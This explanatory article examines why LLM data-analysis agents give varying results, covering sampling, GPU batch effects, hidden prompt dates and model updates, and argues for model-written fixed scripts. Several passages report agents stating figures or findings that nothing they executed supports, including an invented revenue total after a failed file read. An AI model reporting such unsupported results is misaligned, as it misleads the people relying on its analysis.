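# Language-model agents in data analysis: varying results, fabricated outputs, and the case for having the model write a fixed script

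## How language-model agents analyse data

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task in several steps. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In data analysis, the tools are mostly database queries and short programs, and the goal is to answer a question about the data. Firms already use such agents for work that analysts did by hand. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, a finance analyst at OpenAI can type a question into a chat and get a chart comparing revenue across geographies in minutes. Finding the right tables and writing the queries used to take the analyst hours.

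Unlike a spreadsheet formula, an agent may return different figures for the same file on different runs, and it occasionally reports a figure that nothing in the data supports. Following one small task from the file to the reported number shows where these problems can arise.

### A monthly revenue report

For example, a firm might sell in two regions, North and South. At the start of each month, someone needs the previous month's revenue by region, and the only source is an orders file that the shop software exports. A real export might have thousands of rows, but eight rows from March contain the usual data problems.

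| Row | Order | Date | Type | Region | Amount (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 | 3 March | sale | North | 120 |
| 2 | 1002 | 5 March | sale | South | 200 |
| 3 | 1002 | 5 March | sale | South | 200 |
| 4 | 1003 | 9 March | sale | (blank) | 90 |
| 5 | 1004 | 14 March | sale | North | 150 |
| 6 | 0987 | 17 March | refund | South | −60 |
| 7 | 1005 | 22 March | sale | South | 110 |
| 8 | 1004 | 28 March | refund | North | −50 |

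Rows 2 and 3 are one sale that the software exported twice. Row 4 has no region code. Row 6 is a refund for an order from February, and row 8 is a partial refund for the sale in row 5.

There is no correct total until the firm decides what counts. Its rule has three parts:

- Rows that agree in every column after the row number count once.
- A refund lowers the revenue of the month in which the firm pays it, in the region on the refund row.
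- A row without a region code goes on a separate line, "unassigned", and still counts towards the firm's total.

North's total is then 120 + 150 − 50 = 220 dollars. South's total, without the duplicate, is 200 + 110 − 60 = 250. The unassigned line is 90, so the firm's total for March is 220 + 250 + 90 = 560. Both rows for order 1004 belong in the totals because they differ in date, type and amount.

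Other totals are easy to reach. Adding up the amount column as it stands gives 760, which is wrong because the duplicate row counts a sale that never happened. Dropping the row with the blank region gives 470. Commercial products also differ in how they treat refunds. Lebesgue, an analytics service for online shops, books a refund in the month of the original order, while the shop platform Shopify books it in the month of the return. Lebesgue's practice would move row 6 back to February and make March 620, a legitimate answer under a different rule. March's figure could then keep changing for as long as customers returned March orders. The firm's rule is closer to the one in *Sales Report*, a help page from the shop platform SHOPLINE, where refunds appear as negative values on the day they occur.

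Neither 760 nor 470 looks wrong, though. Sara Altman and Simon Couch of Posit, which makes data-science software, see this as a general difference between data analysis and programming. An agent that writes software can often run tests to check whether its code works, but it is often less clear whether the result of an analysis is correct.

### From tokens to the reported figure

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, or a few digits. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their illustration the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. Software picks one token from this distribution (a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable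 one) and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and after "all" the word "the" rises to 0.77. In symbols, the model computes

P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

the probability of token number i given every token before it, including those that the model itself has just produced.

A language model produces digits the same way it produces words. When a model without tools writes that March revenue was 560, the 560 is a likely continuation of the text so far. Models can do a fair amount of arithmetic this way, especially if they write out the intermediate sums, because they can then use each sum to predict the next. An error in an early sum can therefore affect the later ones.

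To get a calculation from something other than token prediction, the model needs tools. It cannot open a file or run a line of code itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits a request in a set format, a tool call, and other software carries the request out. With the orders file the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Software sends the model the question, the firm's rule and a description of the available tools, one of which runs Python code.
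2. The model writes a tool call containing a few lines of code that open the file and print the first rows.
3. A computer runs the code. The model has no part in this step.
4. The software adds the printed output, as text, to everything that came before and sends it all back to the model.
5. The model writes another tool call, perhaps to remove duplicates and add up the regions, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. Once the model produces a message without a tool call, the loop normally ends and the user reads that message.

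*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Each call adds text to the history, and the model can only process a limited amount at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter one when it passes a threshold. In an early version, the replacement was a summary written by the model. By the end of a long run, the model could therefore be working from its own paraphrase of a figure that a program had printed near the start.

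Even in a short run, the model generates the final message by predicting tokens, as it does all its text. If the program printed 560, the model will usually repeat that number, but the basic loop has no step that checks the number in the message against the program's output.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agent systems on 100 scientific research tasks. They had another agent, which they had calibrated against human experts, compare each final report with the code, logs and data behind it. In 60.5% of the 800 runs, the report made claims that nothing the agent had executed could support. These were whole research projects averaging 92 steps, so the rate should be much lower for a revenue total that takes five. But the weakness they identified does not depend on length, because nothing required the agent to check its report before finishing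 against the files that would refute it, even though they were in the same directory.

### Three arrangements

The firm can get its March figure from a model in at least three ways, which differ in how much the model still has to do when someone needs the figure.

In the simplest method, someone pastes the table and the rule into a chat, and the model reads the rows and states the answer without running any code. It has to spot the duplicate, subtract the refunds, set the blank region apart and add up the rest, all by producing tokens. This may well work for eight rows, but longer tables are harder. *TableRoute* (2026) tested three models from 2024 with the whole table in the prompt, and their accuracy fell from 76% on tables of up to 2,048 tokens to 64% on tables above 6,144. At perhaps twenty tokens a row, 6,144 tokens is about 300 orders. Newer models probably do better, but researchers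 still avoid this method when they want exact values. In *SleuthBench*, a test of how well models find patterns in tables, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) gave even the Claude and GPT models of 2026 a Python tool and kept the table out of the prompt. Their reason, for which they cite studies from 2024, was that models alone are unreliable at looking up a cell or retrieving a row.

Models can sometimes answer more questions correctly by reading a table than by writing code. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) compared a model that answers straight from the table with a system that writes Python, using a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables. On one question about an average, the reading model answered 918.67 and the code returned the correct 922. Over the whole set, however, only reading gave the right answer on 768 questions, and only code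 did on 315. Wikipedia tables often mix words and numbers in a single cell, which may partly explain the result. An orders file with one amount per row suits code much better.

The next way is to run the agent directly, so that it carries out the whole task from scratch every month. It goes through the loop above, writes code for that month only and reports a figure. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) describes a system that works this way. The model receives the question, the file paths, the column types and a preview of each table, and writes a program that loads the full files and prints the statistics. If the program crashes, a second model receives the error message and tries to fix the program.

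The computer now does the arithmetic and reads every row, including those the model does not read, but the model still decides what the code should do. If the preview stops before row 3, the model will not see the duplicate unless it writes code to look for one. Jia and colleagues found that six models with Python gave fully correct answers to 83.8% of questions about data quality, such as which label in a column stands for a missing value, on tables of only 1,000 rows.

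*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that evaluates its own progress "rather than following a fixed script". If a query returns no rows, the agent looks for the cause and tries another. If a user gives no date range, it may assume the last seven or thirty days. Xu and colleagues noticed that employees kept asking for the same reports, so they added workflows, which store a recurring analysis as a reusable set of instructions. Because these instructions are text for the model to act on, a weekly report still depends on what the agent does with them that week.

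An agent's use of Python therefore doesn't guarantee that its analysis is consistent or has been checked. The agent that ran code in March will write new code in April, perhaps treating the blank region differently, and neither version is checked unless somebody reads it. A user may not even know whether the agent ran any code. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT writes and runs Python for "some" data-analysis tasks, and advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions when it does.

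With a fixed script, the model does its work before the month's orders come in. The firm writes down its rule, and a model, possibly working as an agent, turns the rule into a program. Someone checks the program, for instance by running it on the eight rows above and checking that it gives 220, 250, 90 and 560. The firm saves that version. Every month, a computer runs it on the new export, and the program itself puts the totals into the report. In *Tools*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) describes such scripts, which he can run "100, 200, or even 300 times" without calling a model again. He likes them because a person can review the formula once and need not review every result.

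A saved script only has this effect if the model is also kept out of the steps before and after it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes folders of instructions and ready-made code that an agent can load when a task needs them. One contains a Python script that extracts the form fields from a PDF. The script is the same each time, but the agent decides whether to run it. If the firm gave its revenue script to an agent in this way, the calculation would be fixed, but the model would still decide whether to run it and would still write the sentence reporting the total.

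| Step in producing April's figure | Reading the table | Running the agent directly | Fixed script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to treat duplicates, refunds and blanks | model, in April | model, in April | settled earlier, in checked code |
| Writing the code | no code | model, in April | done earlier |
| Adding up the amounts | model, in April | computer | computer |
| Putting the figure into the report | model, in April | model, in April | computer |

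Any of the three arrangements could return 560 for the eight rows of March. But the firm needs a figure every month, from files that nobody will read row by row, and it will have no hand-calculated total to check it against. Which arrangement should the firm use, and why?

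## Why the same request can give different outputs

In two of the three arrangements, the model makes decisions every time the firm needs a figure. Those decisions may differ from one run to the next, even if the file, the question and the settings stay the same.

Nondeterminism is variation in output between runs whose input and settings look identical to the user. For example, the firm might send its March orders and its rule to an agent twice in one afternoon and get 560, then 470. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever the input, the program and its environment are the same. Language models can do this too if their entire configuration stays fixed, according to *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026). But people who use a model over the internet can't see or control most of that configuration, so the paper suggests "practical non-determinism" as a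 more accurate term.

Other problems can look much like nondeterminism to a user. A model that returns 760 on every run is deterministic, even if the correct total is 560. If it returns 560 every time but words the answer differently, it is nondeterministic but still correct. If the total changes when the user writes "sales" instead of "revenue", the model is sensitive to wording, and the user can see that the two requests differ. If the same request gives 560 in spring and 470 in autumn because the provider has replaced the model, the two answers came from different programs.

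### Sampling and temperature

The most obvious source of variation is deliberate: software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. These come from scores, called logits, by way of the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens the model could produce.

Suppose an agent is planning its analysis of the orders file and has written "Rows with a blank region should be". A real model would score many thousands of possible next tokens, but three are enough to show the effect.

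| Next token | Logit z | exp(z / 1) | Probability at T = 1 | exp(z / 0.5) | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 54.60 | 86.7% |
| dropped | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 7.39 | 11.7% |
| flagged | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 1.00 | 1.6% |

At temperature 1, "kept" is 2.7 times as likely as "dropped". Halving the temperature raises that ratio to 7.4 and increases the chance that two runs draw the same word at this point from 51% to 77%.

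A lower temperature makes the model choose the highest-scoring token more often, even when that token is wrong. If the model had given the score of 2 to "dropped", which breaks the firm's rule, halving the temperature would have raised the share of rule-breaking runs from 66.5% to 86.7%.

The random draws come from a generator that produces a fixed series of numbers from a starting value, the seed. Reusing the seed reproduces the series, so in principle a user could repeat a run at any temperature, as long as the probabilities are also the same in both runs.

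### Temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software treats a temperature of zero as a special case and always takes the top token, a method called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, so many people expect it to give identical output every time. AI companies' documentation disagrees on this. Cohere's page *Temperature* says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output", while Anthropic warned in its 2025 reference for programmers that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

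In 2024, Atil and colleagues reported that results were unstable even under settings that were supposed to be deterministic, and that outputs became less consistent as they got longer. Ouyang and colleagues studied the same problem in code written by ChatGPT. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* offered an explanation of where the variation comes from.

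The differences start with how computers add. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all very close to zero.

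Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Running a model involves almost none of the operations in which the order those calculations finish affects the result. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The lab disagrees with a common explanation that the order of addition changes between identical requests because a GPU adds up results in whatever order they finish. It quotes a version of this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

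To use its chips efficiently, a server groups requests from different users into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each of a chip's cores can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. Splitting the sum changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

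The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests, handled together, gives the same outputs. But a user can't see or control what other people are sending at the same time, so the variation looks random to the user.

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't affect the text, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question under two hardware set-ups. At one point in the answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under the first set-up. Under the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word each time, and the model continued from different text.

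Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The lab counted distinct texts but didn't check them for errors.

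Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of four small open models, using greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two of the four were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. On AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two models that didn't reason at length, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 2 percentage points.

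The AIME figure looks dramatic because the test has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the same reasoning model's answers diverged at some point between set-ups, but the different texts usually led to equally good results overall, and accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues did not test models above 70 billion, so the effect may differ in size in the much larger models that firms use now.

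### The cost of repeatable output

Engineers can remove this variation, but the model may then run slower or use more memory. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a server with one GPU and a smaller Qwen model produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds using standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved kernel took 42. The company had done little to optimise the code, so these figures probably overstate the slowdown.

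Yuan and colleagues reduced the rounding errors instead. Models usually calculate in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. When the team switched to a 32-bit format with about seven digits, the share of answers that diverged on the set of 500 problems fell from over 90% to 2.2%, but memory use and running time doubled. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and kept divergence below 3.4%. More precise arithmetic makes flipped tokens rare, whereas a fixed order of addition can rule them out.

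Even with a fixed order, the batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on one type of chip, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). A provider that runs the same request on two generations of GPU could still return different texts. The paper's system, ReproFuse, gives bit-identical results across generations by using only operations that every chip rounds in the same way.

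### What hosted services offer

A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can use these remedies. Customers of the leading hosted models have less control, and as of late 2026 many can no longer set the temperature to zero.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature and two related settings because some values return an error. Anthropic extended this restriction to its small, fast model in October with Claude Haiku 5.5, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default temperatures.

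According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, programmers must remove temperature from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. A firm could therefore have the revenue report written at temperature zero if it accepted a weaker model that doesn't reason first. For analysis with several steps, the loss in accuracy could easily outweigh the gain in consistency.

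A user may also believe that a setting is active when it isn't. Many firms reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. One such gateway, OpenRouter, ignores any temperature sent to Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A program written for an older model would keep sending a temperature of zero, with no effect and no error message.

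Some services let users set a seed, but that doesn't guarantee identical output either. According to the developer site Barking Iguana, repeating a request with the same seed to Cohere's models on Amazon's cloud service should return the same result, but Cohere does not fully guarantee it. When a feature needs identical output for an audit, the site recommends storing the first result and reusing it. This would keep the firm's March figure stable, but not April's, which needs a new request.

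### Hidden changes

Two requests that look identical to the user can differ because providers often add their own text before the user's message. This text, called a system prompt, commonly includes the current date. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called the model Qwen3 through OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no internet access, it still gave the correct date.

One study measured the effect of the date by giving nine open models the same questions under every date in 2024 and changing nothing else. None of the questions depended on the date. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming tasks and 14 on school mathematics. These are the extremes of a whole year, so results on two ordinary days will usually be much closer. No date was consistently good or bad, and a date that helped one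 model was no more likely than chance to help another.

Most of the answers that changed were ones to which the model gave a low probability. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% where the answer stayed the same all year and 42% where it changed. As in the "know" and "have" example, when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, almost any disturbance can change which one is chosen. Rewording the system prompt in six ways caused about as much variation in Llama's accuracy as changing the date. The date seems to act like any other small change of wording, except that it is hidden from the user.

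The researchers also tested a hosted model, GPT-5.1, over one week in December 2025, at temperature zero and with reasoning turned off. Its accuracy varied by up to 4 points between days. They ran each test twice a day, and the two scores always matched. This is more consistent than the Feynman experiment would suggest. However, different texts can receive the same score, and a multiple-choice answer can vary far less than a 1,000-token essay.

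The date can also change which month the firm's report covers. A request for "last month's revenue" means March on 30 April and April on 1 May. The model needs the date to answer the request, so someone who reruns it unchanged a day later may get a different month's revenue.

The model can change as well. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI moved it to a newer version in June and again in August, and programs that use this name get the new model automatically. A more specific name gives better protection, but the software around the model can still change. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing how its servers run the model, without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). In March, it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and told customers they didn't need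 to do anything. A firm that uses the model to read scanned invoices might have got different amounts from the same scan before and after the fix. OpenAI announced these changes, but the person who reads the monthly report is unlikely to follow a changelog for programmers.

### How agents enlarge small differences

In a single reply, a flipped token changes the text that follows. In an agent it can also change which code runs, and therefore what the model learns about the data. Two runs on the March file, both with the firm's rule in the prompt, might go like this:

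- **Run A** begins by printing the first five rows. The model sees that row 4 has no region. It writes code that removes the duplicate and puts the 90 dollars on a separate line, and it reports 560.
- **Run B** begins by removing the duplicate and asking for totals by region. The code uses pandas, a common Python library for tables, which by default leaves out rows with a missing region when it groups by that column. The output shows 220 for North and 250 for South. The model adds them and reports 470.

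The first difference could be as small as whether the model began with "look at" or "calculate". After that, each run continues from its own earlier text and results. The rule mentions rows without a region code, so in run B a careful model would check for them, but the printed output shows no such row.

The longer a task is, the more chances two runs have to make different choices. If two runs had a 98% chance of making the same choice at each step, independently of the other steps, they would make the same choices throughout a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). For a 200-step task, this falls to about 2%.

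Experiments on single replies gave similar results. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked a model to reason step by step before choosing an answer, the date affected its accuracy more. They had expected the reasoning to reduce the effect. The date changed some of the first words of the reasoning, and the rest followed from those words. In an agent, tool outputs can add more variation, for instance if someone adds an order to the database between two runs.

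Tools can also lead different runs to the same result. One run might remove duplicates before filtering by date and another afterwards, and both programs would print 560. An error message or a surprising total may lead the model to recheck its work and correct it. So runs with different code and wording will often produce the same result. The reported numbers differ when the runs make different choices that affect the total, such as what to do with the blank region.

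### A model that always repeats itself

Suppose a provider removed all of this variation. The model always picks the most likely token, the kernels are batch-invariant, every chip is the same, no hidden date enters the prompt, nobody updates the model, and the tools behave identically on every run. The firm sends the March file, the code fails to open it, and the model reports a made-up revenue figure of 615 dollars anyway.

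If the firm repeats the request, it will get 615 every time, because the same computation takes place on each run. A hundred matching answers are therefore no more evidence than one, though an employee might take them as strong confirmation. With an ordinary model, a second run might have opened the file and returned 560, and the disagreement would have given someone a reason to check.

Let f(x) be the figure that the model reports for file x, and g(x) the correct figure under the firm's rule. Determinism means that f(x) is always the same for a given x. The report is correct only if f(x) also equals g(x), and determinism does not make that any more likely.

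Repeatable output makes a fault easier to find. An engineer can reproduce the output of 615, see that the file failed to open, change one thing and run the request again. If the model's output varies, the failure might not recur for weeks.

April's orders are a different x, so the model receives different tokens and may write different code. It might open the file and calculate the total correctly, or it might invent another number. This would be uncertain even if all hundred runs on March's orders had correctly returned 560, because those runs tested the model on only one file.

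## How repeated analyses of the same data come apart

Runs can give different results even when none contains a mistake. In the earlier example, one run reported 470 because its code broke the firm's rule. But suppose an employee asks an agent for March revenue without stating the rule. One run counts refunds in the month when the firm pays them and reports 560. Another counts them in the month of the original order, as Lebesgue does, and reports 620. Both programs work and use real rows, and an accountant could defend either total.

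How to treat refunds is an analytical choice, meaning a decision that the task leaves open and that can change the result. The file contains other such choices. If "revenue" means sales before refunds, March comes to 670. The figure of 760 is still an error, because it includes the duplicate sale.

An analytical choice can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose February's revenue was 600 under the firm's rule, and row 6 is the only refund for an earlier month's order. If refunds are counted in the month the firm pays them, revenue falls from 600 in February to 560 in March. If they are counted in the month of the order, it rises from 540 to 620. Two runs that differed only in this choice would show a 7% decline and 15% growth.

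### 480 attempts at one analysis

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how often this kind of thing happens in a realistic task. Their data were 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, in 12 files, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They wanted to know how often departments reappoint people, and wrote instructions of the sort a manager might give a junior analyst:

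1. Combine the 12 files into one table.
2. Sort the records, and mark a record as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation have appeared before.
3. For each organisation and year, count the appointments and reappointments and calculate the reappointment rate.
4. Fit a regression line relating the reappointment rate to the number of appointments.
5. Plot the points and the line.

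Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received the task, either as one long prompt or as five prompts in a row, at four temperature settings from 0 to 1. Each of the 48 combinations had ten attempts, which makes 480. (GPT-5-mini doesn't accept a temperature setting, so all its attempts ran at the default of 1.)

Some attempts failed in an easily visible way, producing no result. With five prompts, the model wrote five scripts, and an error in one stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with the single prompt but none with the five prompts, because its second script always mishandled the file paths.

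Cui and Alexander then compared the completed outputs with a human's analysis. They counted an output as agreeing only if it matched exactly after rounding, so one extra row made a whole table fail. Agreement was lowest in steps 2 and 3, where the scripts prepare the data, and tended to be higher for the regression. The strict test makes the differences look larger than they were. Many of the individual reappointment rates were equal or close to the human's, and nearly all the others were lower.

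They measured consistency as the share of attempts in each group of ten that matched the group's most common output. If seven attempts gave the same table, the group scored 0.7. Some groups scored below 1 even at temperature zero, where numerical effects like those described in the last section can still change a token.

The regression slopes differed in size and sign. In some attempts the slope was positive, meaning that organisations with more appointments had higher reappointment rates, and in others it was negative. The estimates formed distinct clusters, which suggests that the scripts processed the data in a limited number of ways, each producing a different result. Cui and Alexander traced the differences mainly to details of data preparation that the instructions did not specify.

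Sorting is one choice that can change the result. Suppose two records share a name, position, organisation and year, and the original data mark only one as a reappointment. If the unmarked record comes first, it stays unmarked and the script counts one reappointment. If the marked record comes first, it keeps its mark, and the script treats the other as a repeat and counts two reappointments.

Missing values had a similar effect. About 1.5% of the records (roughly 56) have no organisation listed. Grouping by organisation with pandas' default settings drops these records, as run B did with the blank region, while a script that labels them "unknown" keeps them and could add up to 12 points, one per year, to a regression that has about 200.

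Some scripts also left out files or read the years differently. Leaving out a whole year is hard to defend when the instructions were to include every year, so the spread in this study includes errors as well as legitimate choices.

Most of these differences didn't affect the conclusion. The standard test divides the slope by its standard error to get a t-statistic, and analysts usually call a relationship statistically significant if the t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. In most attempts it was close to zero, as in the human analysis, and with five prompts it never passed 2 in either direction. A few attempts with the single prompt gave values that could have led an analyst to report a significant relationship. Someone who ran the task only once and got one of those values would have had no reason to doubt it.

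The models wrote their code in one go, without access to its output, so this was a test of code-writing rather than of agents. An agent could print the combined table, find that it has 11 years instead of 12, and fix the script, which should remove some of the errors. Checking the output would help less with sorting or missing organisations, because the table looks fine whichever way they are handled.

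### Human analysts and agents on the same data

Human analysts disagree in much the same way. In a 2018 experiment, 29 research teams used the same data on football players to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. As Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), these differences accumulated from reasonable decisions, not from a lack of expertise. In a later study of immigration and social policy, 73 teams disagreed even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

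Bertran and colleagues gave the football data and two other datasets to agents that could run code and inspect the results. They specified which quantity to estimate, so that results couldn't differ because agents were measuring different things. A second model checked each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for invalid methods or invented results. Results from the remaining runs still varied widely. On a question about television news and political views, some of these runs found a positive effect and others a negative one.

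These results don't show how much a single agent varies from one run to the next. Bertran and colleagues used four models at temperature 1 and gave the agents five attitudes, ranging from sceptical to intent on finding support for the hypothesis. Between those two extremes, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how much an opinion in the prompt matters. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes 20 runs of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on an immigration question. Telling the agents to take an anti-immigration view changed their methods, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Either way, repeating a leading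 question ten times doesn't show what a neutral question would have produced.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows most clearly how much results can depend on one choice. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a large American share fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be true because the fund's price rose over the period. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but at most 0.25 among agents that had made the same choice.

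Some choices are much harder to spot than the choice between dollars and shares. To measure how efficient the market was, many agents calculated the correlation between successive price changes. Some used the correlations as they were, and others used their absolute values. The typical trend was −0.6% a year with the original correlations and +1.6% with the absolute values. A reader would probably have to open the code to find the reason for the difference.

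A similar human experiment with 164 finance teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, but they explored fewer options than the human teams. All 150 agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged the agents' choice.

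### Stable averages and changing answers

A system can have the same accuracy on every run but get different questions right each time. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, tested a system in which some model calls plan the analysis and others write the code. The system answered the same 100 database questions three times with each of three models, at temperature zero.

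| Model | Correct in runs 1, 2 and 3 | Correct every time | Wrong every time | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 65 | 28 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 38 | 41 | 21 |

With DeepSeek, the system scored 60 in both of its first two runs. In each run, 49 of the correct answers were to questions it always got right, and the other 11 came from the 22 questions with mixed results. The totals imply that, despite the equal scores, the results changed on at least eight questions, with at least four going from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right.

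The average is useful for choosing between systems, but a person who needs the answer to one question has to know how stable that answer is. With Sonnet 4.5, 93 of the 100 questions had the same outcome in all three runs, meaning that the three answers were all right (65 questions) or all wrong (28 questions). The wrong answers to a question could still differ from one another.

### Looking up facts and making judgements

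Answers vary much less when a question has one short answer and the text contains it. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models 500 questions, each about a given text, and repeated every question 50 times at temperature zero. For each question, they grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "2012" and "year 2012", and measured the share of answers in the largest group. They summarise the result as over 99% agreement, but the figures for each model and question set range from 97% to 99.8%. Another language model decided which answers were equivalent, and such judges were right about 94% of the time in a separate test, so differences of a point or two mean little.

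The models in that test, such as GPT-4o, were old by 2026, yet their results were almost perfectly consistent across runs. Reading the date on an invoice leaves a model little to decide. It might write the date in different ways, but the date would be the same.

A judgement about a whole document is less stable. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models read about 600 company reports and transcripts of calls with investors. The models had to estimate, from each text alone, how likely the share price was to do badly, stay roughly level or do well over the next quarter, and Lee and colleagues took the most probable outcome as the model's decision. When a model read the same text again, its decision changed about one time in ten, though one model was much steadier than the other. Lee and colleagues stated in the prompt that this was not a full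 investment recommendation, but an investor might well treat it as one.

The probabilities changed much less. On a related measure, decisions changed for 7% of the company reports on rereading, while the probabilities shifted by only about 5 percentage points on average. When two outcomes are nearly tied, as two tokens can be, a shift of that size can change which one ranks first. Reporting the probabilities along with the label would show readers when a decision was close.

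Numerical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), models recommended how much of a household's money to put into shares. Repeating a prompt moved the recommended share by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model, while changing the household's answer to one question about risk moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), one model call wrote advice in words and a second turned it into numbers. Most of the variation came from writing new advice rather than from converting the same advice again.

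Open-ended searches for a pattern also give unstable conclusions, even with recent language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) used simulated monthly investment returns, so the right answer was known. Each agent received 700 months of data and eight possible predictors. It could try various forecasting models, then had to decide whether its best one would predict returns better than the historical average. Liu ran each agent three times on each of 40 datasets, half of which contained no real predictor.

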